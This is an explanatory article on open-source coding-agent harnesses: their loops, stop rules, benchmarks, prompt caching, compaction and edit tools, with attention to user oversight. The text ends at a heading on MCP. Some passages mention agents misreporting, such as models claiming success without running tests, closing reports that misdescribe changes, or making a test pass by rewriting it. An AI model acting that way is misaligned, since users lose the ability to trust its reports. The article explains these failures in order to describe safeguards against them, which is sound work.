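# Open-source coding agents and how their interfaces shape user control

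## What a coding agent is, and what "open source" covers

A coding agent is a language model combined with a harness, and it can take actions in a software project over many steps. The model only takes in and produces text. The harness is the rest of the agent, a program that sends text to the model, carries out the actions specified in the model's output, determines which of them need the user's permission, and shows the user what is happening. In an open-source coding agent, anyone may read, change and share the harness's code.

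*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition to compare the source code of eleven systems. It divides a harness into seven parts: the loop that alternates between model and action, the connection to the model, the tools, memory handling, the permission system, the coordination of several agents, and the means of adding extensions. Many papers say "scaffold" where others say "harness". A person uses the agent through a front end on top of the harness, such as a terminal or an editor. Agents vary widely in size, with about 100 lines of Python in the research baseline mini-swe-agent and about 1.1 million lines of Rust in OpenAI's Codex CLI.

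Some terms from programming and from language models come up constantly:

- A repository is the folder that holds a project's files together with the history of their changes.
- A diff is a listing of the lines that a change removes and adds.
- A commit is a change saved into the repository's history, with a short message.
- A pull request is a proposal to merge commits into a project, which its maintainers can discuss, accept or turn down.
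- A token is the unit in which a model reads and writes text, often a short word or a piece of a longer one.
- The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once.

### One small repair

SymPy is a Python library for algebra. A user once filed an issue (a public bug report) saying that its function `kernS` crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`. According to the error message, the variable `kern` was "referenced before assignment", meaning that a line used it before any line had given it a value. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reprints the issue as an example of a well-specified task. An agent might work on the issue as follows.

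The user opens a terminal in the SymPy repository, starts the agent, pastes in the issue and asks for a fix. The harness puts together the first text for the model from its own standing instructions, a description of the available tools, any instruction file the project has (a text file of advice for agents, such as AGENTS.md), and the user's message. It sends this to the model, which usually runs on a company's servers.

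At this point the model has the issue but none of the code, so it makes a tool call, which is a structured request that the harness can carry out. Here it requests a search for the definition of `kernS`. The harness runs the search on the user's machine and appends the result to the conversation. The model then fetches the file with another tool call. Its context now contains the faulty line and the lines above it, which give `kern` a value only in some cases.

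The model next outputs a request to replace a few lines. Depending on the approval mode, a setting that determines which kinds of action need permission, the harness either writes the change to disk or makes an approval request, showing the user a diff and waiting for a response. The same check applies to the commands that run the example from the issue and then SymPy's existing tests. It matters more for commands because they can do anything the user's account can do unless a sandbox (a limit enforced by the operating system or a container) prevents it.

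If a test fails, the harness passes the error text back to the model, the model requests another edit, and the cycle repeats. Once the tests pass, the model writes a closing message with no tool call, and the harness stops and displays the message. The user now has a modified file, the model's closing report, and the trajectory, which is the full record of messages, tool calls and results in order. The model writes the report and may describe the change wrongly, whereas the diff and the test output come directly from the tools. The user can then commit the change, open a pull request or discard the change.

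The model never accessed a file directly in any of this. Everything the user could see, refuse or reverse went through the harness, so the harness is where to look for user control.

### From Aider to Hermes

Early agents left much more of this work to the user. Paul Gauthier's Aider, from 2023, is a chat program in the terminal. The user picks the files, the model writes its edits in an agreed text format, and the harness applies them. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source of thirteen open agents and found that Aider's model has no tools to call, so it cannot open a file the user has not supplied. After an edit, however, Aider can automatically run checks and tests and send the errors back to the model.

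SWE-agent, a research system from Princeton, took the opposite approach in 2024. It gave the model special commands for viewing, searching and editing code and let the model decide what to do next. Its creators called the commands and their output formats the agent-computer interface. OpenDevin, a community project soon renamed OpenHands, appeared the same year. Most of the field followed, and in nine of Rombaut's thirteen systems the model chooses every step.

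In 2025 the large laboratories released command-line agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI in April, and later Google's Gemini CLI. OpenCode also dates from 2025 but became popular mostly in 2026. Rombaut recorded 135,000 stars for it on the code-hosting site GitHub early that year, and by 10 July Barbaste and colleagues counted about 184,000, the most for any dedicated coding agent. Stars are public bookmarks, so they measure attention and are a poor guide to use. Hermes, from Nous Research, is part coding agent and part personal assistant, and gathered about 212,000 stars within five months of its release. Pi, by Mario Zechner, is more minimal, with a small core, seven tools, and extensions for nearly everything else.

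### Which parts are open

An open licence on a harness covers the program on the user's machine, but not the model or the service that runs the model. Codex CLI has an Apache 2.0 licence, so anyone may modify and redistribute it, but the OpenAI models it normally uses are closed. OpenCode and Pi let the user choose among many providers, including some that serve open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Users control the harness, the model and the service only when they run an open-weight model on their own hardware with an open harness.

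Claude Code is closed source. Anthropic distributes it as a compiled program with no public source repository, so Rombaut left it out of his comparison. A snapshot of its source became public in March 2026, and Barbaste and colleagues analysed it, but the program is still not open source because being able to read code does not give anyone a licence to use it. By July, Anthropic was shipping version 2.1.206, and nobody outside the company can check how closely the snapshot matches that version.

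An open-source licence covers a harness's code but not the model service behind it, as the Gemini CLI case shows. Google developed Gemini CLI in the open under Apache 2.0. On 19 May 2026, Lyalin and Mullen (2026) announced in *An important update* that Antigravity CLI, a new program that Google publishes without source code, would replace it. Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts* confirms that free users and subscribers to the consumer plans lost access to the model service through Gemini CLI on 18 June. Companies with enterprise licences and holders of paid API keys (the credentials a program uses to call a model directly) kept their access. Gemini CLI's code remains available, and Alibaba maintains a separate copy, or fork, called Qwen Code.

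Open projects can also stall when their maintainers run out of time. Aider had its last stable release in February 2026, and by July Barbaste and colleagues described it as in de facto maintenance mode, with new development happening in a community fork, aider-ce. By contrast, Block, the payments company that created the agent goose, contributed it to the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation announced on 9 December 2025. The repository moved in April 2026 (Neale, 2026, *goose repo and site migrating to aaif*). Goose is no longer controlled by one company, but the Agentic AI Foundation lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which all sell their own agents, among its top tier of members.

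Barbaste and colleagues list the July versions below. They read the source code of each agent except Claude Code, for which they had only the March snapshot. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) tested the October versions in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*.

| System | Maintainer | Harness | Main models | Latest dated position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aider | Gauthier and community | open | many providers | maintenance mode, July 2026 |
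| OpenHands | OpenHands | open | many providers | SDK 1.34.0, July 2026 |
| mini-swe-agent | SWE-agent team | open | many providers | 2.4.6, October 2026 |
| Claude Code | Anthropic | closed | Anthropic | 2.1.206, July 2026 |
| Codex CLI | OpenAI | open | OpenAI | 0.144.1, July 2026 |
| Gemini CLI | Google | open | Google | no consumer service since 18 June 2026 |
| Antigravity CLI | Google | closed | Google | available since 19 May 2026 |
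| OpenCode | Anomaly | open | many providers | 1.18.29, October 2026 |
| Pi | Zechner | open | many providers | 0.85.0, October 2026 |
| Hermes | Nous Research | open | many providers | 0.18.2, July 2026 |
| goose | Agentic AI Foundation | open | many providers | new repository since April 2026 |

In practice, an open harness gives users more control because they can find and change the code that decides when an approval request appears. Users of a closed harness have only its documentation and what they can observe it doing. Few people will read a million lines of Rust, which limits this benefit, but one outsider who does can publish the results, which is how both source-code comparisons above came about.

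### What SWE-bench measures

Comparisons between agents have mostly used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks. Each task comes from a real, resolved issue in one of twelve open-source Python projects, and the SymPy crash is one of them. The agent receives the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code. Tests that the agent never sees then check the result. Those that failed because of the bug must now pass, and those that passed before must still pass.

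A coding agent's benchmark score depends on both the model and the harness. The model can search, edit and test only through the tools the harness provides, and the harness also sets how much output the model gets back, how long a command may run and when to give up. OpenAI noted in 2024 that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of SWE-bench, with an early harness and 28.3% with a better one. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching harnesses changes SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

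*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses such figures to argue that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice among leading models. Its clearest example comes from SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, where six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in the same standard harness. Switching Claude Opus 4.5 from that harness to Claude Code raised its score by 9.5 points, from 45.9% to 55.4%.

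More recent evidence suggests the opposite. In October 2026, Dan and colleagues tested three open-weight models in each of three open harnesses on 642 repaired SWE-bench Pro tasks. Changing the harness changed GLM-5.3's score by 0.9 points, Kimi K3's by 1.7 and Inkling's by 7.5. Across all the runs, the model accounted for 2.7% of the variation in success and the harness for 0.3%, while the task mattered far more than either. Zhang and colleagues had said that this kind of experiment, pairing models of similar ability with different harnesses, could refute their claim.

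Most of the difference between models comes from Inkling, the weakest of the three. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 average within a point of each other, and each one's score varies by about as much between harnesses. Scores near 97% also leave little room for anything to make a difference. The safer reading is that strong models now do about equally well in any competent harness on tasks of this sort, while a weaker model can still score much lower in the wrong one. The harness can still affect cost for a strong model, as Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task in mini-swe-agent as in Pi.

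SWE-bench Verified has stopped being useful for ranking the best systems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that one of the company's models had often failed. In 59.4% of them, the tests or the description had serious faults. Every leading model that OpenAI probed could also reproduce some of the original fixes or task details from memory. A fix can also pass the tests without being good enough for a project's maintainers to merge, according to METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026).

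SWE-bench has a more basic limit for anyone interested in control. No user is present during a run to question a plan or refuse a command, so a harness scores no higher for making either easy. Yet much of the code in the larger harnesses is there for the user. Barbaste and colleagues estimate that the terminal, web and desktop programs and the developer kit make up about three-fifths of OpenCode's source code, excluding tests.

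### Four kinds of user control

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) sorts what that person does into four activities, based on interviews with developers.

A priori control means setting limits before handing over a task, such as the approval mode, a list of things the agent may never delete, or the instruction file. In co-planning, the user and agent settle what a particular task involves and how to split it up. "Never touch the release scripts" is a limit because it configures the agent, while "fix `kernS` first, then add a test for it" is part of a plan because it steers the agent through a task.

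In real-time monitoring, the user follows the agent's actions as they happen and steps in when something looks wrong, such as when a two-line fix in SymPy has led to edits in six files. In post hoc review, the user checks the finished work by reading the diff and running the tests, then corrects it, for example by asking for another attempt. The user might discover at this stage that the agent got a test to pass by rewriting the test.

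Approval requests fall into more than one of these categories, because the user decides before the run which actions will trigger one but answers it during the run, often with little to go on besides the diff or command. Dhanorkar and colleagues speak of "at least" four forms and treat the division by time as a convenient way to organise what people told them. *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026) uses the same four terms and adds that all of them require the user to understand the project well enough to tell when to step in. Someone who has never looked inside SymPy can approve every step of the `kernS` repair, watch the tests pass, and still not know whether the change belongs where the agent put it.

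## The loop that runs the agent, and how it stops

In the SymPy repair, the agent called the model, carried out the actions it requested, and then called it again. Most coding agents run in a loop like this. Some research systems instead use a fixed sequence of steps or a search over many attempts. These choices determine how long an agent works before anyone looks at the result, what happens when it gets stuck, and how much a run costs.

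### The loop in mini-swe-agent

Of the eleven loops that Barbaste and colleagues compared, mini-swe-agent's is the simplest. Without its error handling, it works like this:

```
messages = [standing instructions, the task]
repeat:
    stop if the run has reached a limit
    response = model(messages)
    add response to messages
    for each command in response:
        output = run(command)
        stop if output has the completion marker
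        add output to messages
```

The first line creates a list with two entries, the standing instructions and the user's task (for example, the SymPy issue about `kernS`). Before each call to the model, the harness checks the run against its limits on steps, cost and, since version 2.4, time. It then sends the entire list, because the model retains nothing between calls, and appends the response to it.

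The response contains a shell command, perhaps a search for `kernS`. The harness runs the command, appends the output, and returns to the start of the loop. Each command runs in a new shell, so the model has to repeat any change of directory every time. The advantage, according to the project's description on the Python package index (PyPI, *mini-swe-agent*), is that users can run the commands in a container instead of directly on their machine by swapping a single function call.

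The harness sends most errors back to the model. Gulati (2025) explains in *Notes on mini-swe-agent* that if the response has the wrong format or a command takes too long, the harness adds an error message to the list and continues. Version 2.4 also stops after a set number of consecutive badly formatted responses. To finish, the model runs a command that prints an agreed completion marker.

Since the list of messages is also the trajectory, a user who reads it sees exactly what the model received. The model uses the completion marker to signal that the task is finished, but nothing checks whether the fix works. Rombaut found that the agent crashes if the conversation outgrows the context window.

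A user can step in at two natural points in this loop. The harness can pause after the model responds and before the command runs to ask for approval, or it can add the user's steering message before the next call to the model.

### What larger harnesses add

OpenHands separates the record of a run from what the model receives. Its harness saves each message, tool call, result and pause as an event in a log that it only adds to, and builds the model's input from that log. After a crash, the harness reads the events back, looks for any action without a result, and continues from there. The log is also a tree with a movable current position, so as a form of undo, a user can return to an earlier point and continue from it without deleting what came later.

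This record-keeping takes very little time. Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK*, tested the storage code on 39,870 events from 433 benchmark runs. Saving an event took a median of 0.2 milliseconds and reading back a whole conversation took 4.1 milliseconds, while a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond.

In Aider, the user starts each round, and the harness repeats only the repair work. Aider applies the model's edits and then runs a linter, a program that looks for likely mistakes without running the code. For Python, this means checking the syntax, trying to compile the file, and then running flake8. Aider can also run the project's tests. If something fails, Aider sends the model the error and the surrounding code and asks for a correction, up to three times by default. The user then gets control back, even if the code still fails. This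 keeps each round short, but the user has to decide what to do next far more often than with the other agents.

OpenCode uses its message log as a to-do list. When the agent needs to start a sub-agent or shorten the conversation, the harness adds that job to the log as a pending item, and each pass through the loop picks up one item. If the user closes the program, any unfinished jobs are still in the log when it restarts.

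A single response can contain several tool calls. OpenHands runs them one at a time by default. Pi runs them in parallel, except for edits to the same file, which run one at a time. Parallel calls save time, but a user who sees one action go wrong has less chance to stop the next. Pi also does not run any tool call from a response that hit the length limit, since a truncated command or edit can still look valid.

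### From fixed pipelines to tree search

Rombaut's comparison of thirteen open agents identifies five basic patterns, which he calls loop primitives:

- **ReAct** (short for "reasoning and acting"): the model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses the next one.
- **Generate-test-repair**: the model writes a change, the harness tests it, and the model gets the errors to fix.
- **Plan-execute**: the agent makes a plan before carrying it out.
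- **Multi-attempt retry**: the agent starts the task again after a failed attempt, sometimes with a different model.
- **Tree search**: the agent explores several possible next actions and develops the more promising ones.

Eleven of the thirteen agents combine at least two of these patterns. Aider, for example, runs generate-test-repair rounds inside a conversation that the user drives. SWE-agent can make several complete ReAct attempts and have a model pick the best. The two exceptions are mini-swe-agent, which uses only ReAct, and Agentless, a research system with no agent loop.

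Agentless runs a fixed pipeline of ten stages. It narrows the search from files to functions to lines, generates 20 candidate fixes by default, and chooses one by majority vote. It does not use one candidate's failure to improve another. At the opposite extreme, Moatless Tools uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. It scores each state from −100 to +100 and passes the scores back up the tree, so the agent becomes less likely to explore steps that led to a bad outcome.

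An agent that searches several branches must keep their file changes apart. Moatless Tools holds the changes in memory. DARS-Agent, another research system, resets its container and repeats every action up to the branching point, which gets slower as the run gets longer.

The agents that Rombaut classes as built for interactive use mostly avoid this. Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, OpenCode and Cline (which runs inside a code editor) all follow one sequential ReAct path. This suits a user who is watching, because there is only one current state of the project to inspect and one line of work to interrupt.

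There is little evidence that a more elaborate loop solves more tasks. In the October tests by Dan and colleagues, strong models did about as well in mini-swe-agent as in larger harnesses. Barbaste and colleagues had already noted that mini-swe-agent's published scores were in the same range as OpenHands's, although the scores came from different models and dates. A more elaborate loop matters more when a run crashes, goes wrong or needs a person to step in.

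### Runs that go in circles

Most agents stop when the model sends a response with no tool call. A model that keeps repeating a failed action never sends one. Studies that Rombaut reviews found that failed runs were 12% to 82% longer than successful ones and could use up to four times the resources, so ending a hopeless run early saves resources.

The simplest safeguard is a limit on the number of steps. Gemini CLI stops after 100 turns by default. Hermes allows 90 passes through its loop, then makes one more call for the model to summarise the state of the work. OpenCode has no limit unless the user sets one. When the agent reaches that limit, the harness sends the model a message that its tools are now disabled. Pi's developers deliberately left out limits on steps and cost. A step limit doesn't depend on progress, so it can interrupt a long job that is going well.

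Many harnesses therefore also look for repetition. The table shows the rules that Barbaste and colleagues found in the July 2026 versions (the March snapshot for Claude Code), except for OpenClaw's rule, which comes from its own documentation. OpenClaw is a personal assistant that passes coding work to other agents. The thresholds for OpenHands come from its *Agent Stuck Detector*.

| System | What triggers the rule | What the harness does |
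|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | any of five patterns | can halt the run |
| Gemini CLI | 5 identical tool calls or 10 identical pieces of text | stops the run |
| Hermes | 2 identical failed calls | warns the model; stops after 8 only if the user has turned this on |
| OpenCode | 3 identical calls in a row | asks the user |
| OpenClaw | 3 identical calls in a row | warns the model; ends the turn at 20 |
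| Claude Code, Codex CLI, Pi | no rule | nothing |

Four of the five OpenHands patterns have a numerical threshold, which users can change. With the default thresholds, the patterns are:

- the same action gives the same result four times;
- the same action leads to an error three times;
- the agent sends three messages in a row without progress or any input from the user;
- two different steps alternate for six cycles.

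The fifth is a series of errors about the size of the context window. The detector checks only events since the user's last message, so a new instruction resets the detection.

Gemini CLI and Hermes find repeats by computing a hash, a short value that is always the same for the same input. This catches exact copies with little computation.

How often these rules go wrong depends on what they count as a repeat. Suppose an agent runs the same command every minute to see whether a long build has finished. OpenCode and OpenClaw compare only the call, so the third check triggers their rules even if the build is progressing. OpenHands compares the results too, so changing output does not count as a loop. But it also compares the model's stated reasoning, so a model that rewords its reasoning each time could repeat a useless command without triggering the rule.

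Loops with small variations are harder to catch. An agent might rewrite the same line of `kernS` in ten slightly different ways and fail the same test each time. OpenRouter, a company that connects programs to many models, has a similar tool. Its *Doom Loop Detection* lists loops with changing inputs among the things the tool misses. Gemini CLI partly addresses this problem. After 30 turns on one request, it has a model check at intervals whether the agent is stuck, which requires extra model calls but does not depend on exact repetition.

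OpenCode leaves the decision to the user. According to its documentation, the check for what it calls a "doom loop" is a permission like those for editing files or running commands. This works well when the user is present, since they may know that the build is just slow. But if the user has set the permission to "allow" for an unattended run, the check no longer stops anything. OpenCode has no step limit by default, so it is safer to set one before such a run. In Pi, only the user or an extension they install can detect a loop.

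### Runs that end too soon

A model can also report success before the task is finished. In the SymPy example, it might edit the function and write a confident closing message without running any tests.

Hermes handles this case with a rule its developers call verify-on-stop. When the model sends a closing message, the harness keeps the loop going if the agent has changed any code files and has not verified the work since. Aider checks after every round of edits, while Hermes does much the same thing with fewer checks by waiting until the end. The rule ensures that some check took place, but the user still has to judge whether it was a good one.

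OpenHands' *Goal Completion Loop* describes a stricter option for tasks with a clear end point. The user gives an objective with the `/goal` command, and the agent works until it considers the task done. A second model, the judge, then reads the transcript for evidence such as file contents or test results. It returns a score from 0 to 1, a verdict on whether the objective is complete, and a description of anything missing. The harness sends that description to the agent as its next instruction. This repeats until the judge finds the objective complete or ten rounds have passed.

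If the harness cannot read the judge's verdict, it treats the objective as incomplete, so the error causes extra work rather than a false success.

The judge reads the transcript but cannot run tests itself. OpenHands' example uses the same model for the agent and the judge, so both could miss the same problems. How well the judge works also depends on how the user words the objective. "The example from the issue runs without an error, and the existing tests pass unchanged" gives it more to check than "Fix `kernS`", and also rules out rewriting the tests. Barbaste and colleagues describe both guards but did not measure how often either one catches unfinished work.

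### The cost of resending the conversation

Because the model remembers nothing between calls, the harness sends the conversation again at every step. If each step adds *k* tokens, the first request contains *k* tokens, the second 2*k*, and the *n*th *nk*. The total input is

*k* + 2*k* + … + *nk* = *k* · *n*(*n* + 1) / 2.

At 2,000 tokens per step, a 30-step run sends the model 2,000 × 465 = 930,000 tokens, though the finished conversation is only 60,000 tokens long. Doubling the run to 60 steps brings the total to 3.66 million, almost four times as much. Every request also includes the standing instructions and tool descriptions. If these take up 10,000 tokens, they add another 300,000 over 30 steps.

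This is why long runs get expensive, and why getting stuck in a loop costs more late in a run than early on. In the example, ten wasted steps send 110,000 tokens at the start of the run and 510,000 at the end.

Prompt caching reduces the cost. The model provider keeps the results of processing the start of a conversation and charges less for that part when the next request starts the same way. In the 30-step example, 60,000 tokens are new and 870,000 are repeats. If a provider charged a tenth of the normal price for repeated tokens, the run would cost as much as 147,000 tokens at full price. The total cost still grows with the square of the number of steps, but more slowly.

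Caching works only if the start of the conversation stays exactly the same, which affects how harnesses are built. SWE-agent can save space by removing old tool results, but removing one at every step would keep changing the beginning and make the cache useless. Rombaut found a setting that makes it remove them in occasional batches instead. Hermes gives the model a fixed copy of its saved memory at the start of a session, so that saving a new note does not disturb the cache. Pi calculates the cost of each avoidable cache miss. Cached text also expires, so a user who leaves an approval request unanswered for a long time may pay full price for the whole conversation at the next step.

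### Compaction, and what a summary can lose

Caching does not shrink the conversation, which still has to fit in the context window. Rombaut found seven approaches among the thirteen agents he studied, ranging from doing nothing to letting the model decide when to shorten its own history. The most common is compaction, in which a model writes a summary to replace the older messages. By July 2026, seven of the eleven systems Barbaste and colleagues studied did this automatically once the conversation reached a certain size.

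Compaction also saves money. Suppose a harness replaces the first 15 steps of the example with a 2,000-token summary. The first 15 requests contain 240,000 tokens, writing the summary takes 30,000 more, and the last 15 requests contain 270,000. The total is 540,000, which is 42% less than without the summary. With the cache discount above, the saving is only about a quarter, because the repeated tokens were already cheap. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier OpenHands test in which summaries cut costs by up to half without making the agent perform worse.

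Most harnesses wait longer than that before compacting. Gemini CLI starts at half the model's limit and keeps the latest 30% of the conversation word for word. Hermes also starts at around half. Pi waits until about 16,000 tokens of space remain and keeps the latest 20,000. With a 200,000-token window, none of the three would compact the 30-step example. Waiting preserves detail for longer, but every request in the meantime is larger.

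The summary may leave out something important. Suppose the user wrote at the start, "don't change how `kernS` handles strings", and the agent later tried a fix that broke another function. If the summary includes only the fact that the agent is repairing `kernS`, the model may break the user's rule or try the failed fix again. The user may not realise why, because the original message can still be on the screen.

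Several harnesses try to prevent this:

- Mistral Vibe, an open agent from the French company Mistral, puts the user's earlier messages back alongside the summary.
- OpenCode keeps the last two exchanges with the user word for word, and its summary has set headings for the objective, important details, the state of the work and the next move.
- Pi keeps running lists of the files that the agent has read and changed.
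- Gemini CLI makes an extra call in which the model checks its summary for missing information.

Of these measures, Mistral Vibe's most directly protects a rule that the user gave early on. OpenCode's two exchanges may not reach back that far. Gemini CLI's check could catch any kind of omission by the model, but the check also relies on a model.

Harnesses also differ in whether they keep the original messages. Aider overwrites them with the summary. OpenHands keeps every event in its log, and Hermes closes the old session and links a new one to it, so users of either can look up what the summary missed. The model does not automatically get those details back, so after compaction it is safest to repeat any early instruction that still matters.

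## The tools given to the model, and their effect on results

Each time the loop runs, the harness carries out the tool calls in the model's response, so the model can do only what its tools allow. The tools also affect what the user sees. If the model uses an editing tool to replace one line of a file, the harness can easily show the change as a diff, whereas a shell command that makes the same change may be hard to read. Developers first built special tools to help agents solve more tasks. These tools worked well in 2024, but they make much less difference to current models.

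### The agent-computer interface

A model has to take in every line that the harness sends, whereas a programmer can skim a long file. An ordinary shell is awkward for a model because a command can print thousands of lines or change a file without showing the result. "SWE-agent: Agent-Computer Interfaces Enable Automated Software Engineering" (2024) argues that models need their own interface, just as programmers have editors. SWE-agent gave the model a file viewer that shows 100 lines at a time, a search command that returns a short list of matches, and an edit command that displays the changed lines and rejects edits with syntax errors.

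The next experiments were ablations, which remove or change one part at a time to see how much it contributes. They used GPT-4 Turbo and the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite.

| Interface | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Full SWE-agent interface | 18.0% |
| Edits not checked for syntax errors | 15.0% |
| No edit command | 10.3% |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% |
| Search shows matches one at a time | 12.0% |
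| No search command | 15.7% |
| Ordinary shell only | 11.0% |

A badly designed tool could be worse than none. When the search command showed matches one at a time, the model tended to page through all of them and solved fewer tasks than it did with no search command. Smaller differences in the results are less certain, because three percentage points is only nine tasks.

### From no tools to 69

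Developers disagree about how many tools a model needs. Aider gives its model no tools and instead supplies a map of the repository. According to Rombaut, Aider builds the map with PageRank, the algorithm Google developed to rank web pages, and gives extra weight to files the user has added and names mentioned in the conversation. Moatless Tools has the most tools in Rombaut's comparison, with 37 kinds of action, of which a typical session uses about 15.

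mini-swe-agent has a single tool, the shell. Pi turns on only four of its seven by default, OpenCode has 17, and Hermes registers 69 but shows the model only those that suit the platform it is running on. These counts exaggerate the differences. Every agent in Rombaut's study that lets the model choose its own steps can read, search, edit and run code. Moatless Tools has at least six separate actions for searching alone, while mini-swe-agent does everything with shell commands.

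A limited set of tools can also protect the user's code. AutoCodeRover searches for a bug with eight tools, none of which can change a file or run a command, so the user doesn't have to trust the model to leave the code alone at that stage. mini-swe-agent lacks this protection because the model reads files with a tool that can also delete them.

Some agents let the model write its actions as code. To save steps, the model might write a short Python program that searches every file, changes the matching lines and runs the tests in one step. A user who approves the program approves every action in it. Codex CLI and OpenCode have versions of this, though OpenCode's is experimental.

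Barbaste and colleagues found that Claude Code's instructions tell the model to prefer dedicated tools to the shell partly so that the user can understand and review the work. This is a good reason to have dedicated tools even if they don't improve results.

### One edit in three formats

Editing is where the design of a tool shows most clearly. Suppose that the faulty part of `kernS`, much simplified, looks like this:

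```
hit = False
if ' ' in s:
    kern = '_'
    s = s.replace(' ', kern)
hit = kern in s
```

If `s` contains no space, Python skips the indented lines and `kern` never gets a value. The fix is to indent the last line as well. In a search-and-replace format, the model gives the old text and the new text:

```
old:
    s = s.replace(' ', kern)
hit = kern in s
new:
    s = s.replace(' ', kern)
    hit = kern in s
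```

A search-and-replace edit fails if the old text does not appear in the file exactly as written, or appears more than once. Both failures are easy to detect, so the harness can return an error and the model can try again.

In a unified diff, the model marks removed and added lines and says where they belong:

```
@@ -2,4 +2,4 @@
 if ' ' in s:
     kern = '_'
     s = s.replace(' ', kern)
-hit = kern in s
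+    hit = kern in s
```

The numbers mean the change covers four lines starting at line 2, both before and after the edit. A diff can fail to apply because the model miscounts the surrounding lines or misquotes one of them, even when the change itself is right.

The third format is the whole file, with the fix included:

```
hit = False
if ' ' in s:
    kern = '_'
    s = s.replace(' ', kern)
    hit = kern in s
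(and every other line of the file)
```

When the model edits a file by rewriting all of it, the edit always applies, which makes failures harder to notice. The model may leave out a function or alter an unrelated line, and the harness will save the result. The model also has to write out the entire file to change one line.

Search and replace has become the most common way for coding agents to edit files. Rombaut found this kind of tool in five of 13 agents whose developers had worked independently, and attributes this to models handling exact text more reliably than line numbers or unified diffs. But models differ, so Aider has 13 edit formats and picks one to suit the model. OpenCode gives GPT models a patch format and most others search and replace.

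Harnesses also differ in how they handle an edit when the text to be replaced doesn't exactly match the file. Claude Code returns an error unless the old text matches exactly once. Pi ignores small differences such as curly quotation marks and spaces at the end of a line. OpenCode and Hermes each try nine ways of matching, from exact to increasingly loose. If Gemini CLI finds no match, it uses a model to repair the request.

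Loose matching saves retries, but it can put a change in the wrong place. This is especially risky in Python, where indentation affects what the code does. In the `kernS` example, the whole fix is a change in indentation. A user who reviews the diff can catch a bad match if the harness shows the change it made, not just the one the model requested. Pi displays a preview before it makes the edit.

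A tool's description may also include behavior that the code does not implement. According to the description OpenCode gives the model for its edit tool, an edit will fail if the model has not read the file first. Barbaste and colleagues found no code that checks this.

### Six sets of tools, 11,700 runs

The 2024 ablations changed both what the model could do and how it did it. In *The Devil Is in the Interface*, Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two. They built six sets of tools with roughly the same abilities and tested them with three models (Qwen3-Coder-30B, the weakest, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5). Each model made ten attempts with each set at each of 65 recent issues from the SWE-bench Live benchmark, or 11,700 runs in total.

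The sets of tools were:

- **Shell only**, as in mini-swe-agent.
- **Structured tools**: the shell plus separate tools to search, view part of a file, replace text and create a file.
- **Plain-language search**: the shell plus a sub-agent that looks for code matching a description.
- **Python**: the model writes a program for every action and has no other tool.
- **Hypothesis tracker**: the shell plus a tool for recording possible causes of the bug.
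- **Scratchpad**: the shell plus a tool for writing down thoughts.

Each model solved about the same share of issues whichever set it had. The differences were in how reliably it solved them. To measure this, Xu and colleagues used pass^*k*, the chance that *k* attempts at the same issue all succeed. If *c* of *n* attempts succeeded, then

pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*c*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *c*. With ten attempts and *k* = 9, an issue scores 1 if every attempt succeeded, 0.1 if nine did, and 0 otherwise. The table shows the average over all issues, as a percentage.

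| Tools | Qwen3-Coder-30B | Kimi K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell only | 2.0 | 26.6 | 25.2 |
| Structured tools | 9.4 | 28.0 | 28.3 |
| Plain-language search | 3.2 | 23.5 | 29.5 |
| Python | 0.2 | 24.9 | 25.2 |
| Hypothesis tracker | 3.1 | 26.5 | 27.1 |
| Scratchpad | 1.7 | 24.9 | 24.9 |

Xu and colleagues' headline result is that structured tools made Qwen's repeated attempts 4.7 times more consistent. That ratio makes the gain sound larger than it is, because consistency rose only from 2.0% to 9.4%, equivalent to going from about one issue to about six out of 65. When they repeated the test with 30 attempts per issue, the ratio fell to about 3.2. The stronger models gained only one to three percentage points, although structured tools were the only set that helped all three models on every measure of consistency.

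The likely reason is that Qwen made many mistakes in the shell. It broke the code with a bad edit 1.64 times per run on average, and structured tools cut this to 0.19. Malformed commands fell from 0.96 per run to 0.01. Kimi and Sonnet rarely made these mistakes, so structured tools had few to prevent.

Those stronger models, Kimi and Sonnet, also used about 20% more input tokens with structured tools than with the shell alone. They often combined several shell commands into one step, and separate tools made them split this work into separate steps. Qwen used 32% fewer input tokens with structured tools.

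The paper reports that Python was the cheapest option, with 41.6% fewer steps and 56.3% lower token costs than the shell, and similar success rates. Steps fell by 40% for Qwen, 28% for Kimi and 31% for Sonnet, so the 41.6% figure is closer to the best case than to the average. The saving came from doing more in each step. Python gave the models almost no new abilities, since 97 of the 100 actions that the researchers checked were also possible from the shell. It also did not make any of the models more consistent, and Qwen almost never solved the same issue in all nine attempts.

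With plain-language search, the models found more of the relevant files but also more irrelevant ones, and usually ended up with similar fixes. The hypothesis tracker and the scratchpad changed little. Models mostly used the scratchpad to repeat reasoning they would have written anyway.

In these results, users with a strong model can choose fairly freely between structured tools and code, because the choice has little effect on whether the agent fixes the bug. Structured tools cost somewhat more than code, which packs more into each action, but they make individual actions easier to follow.

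### MCP and the command line

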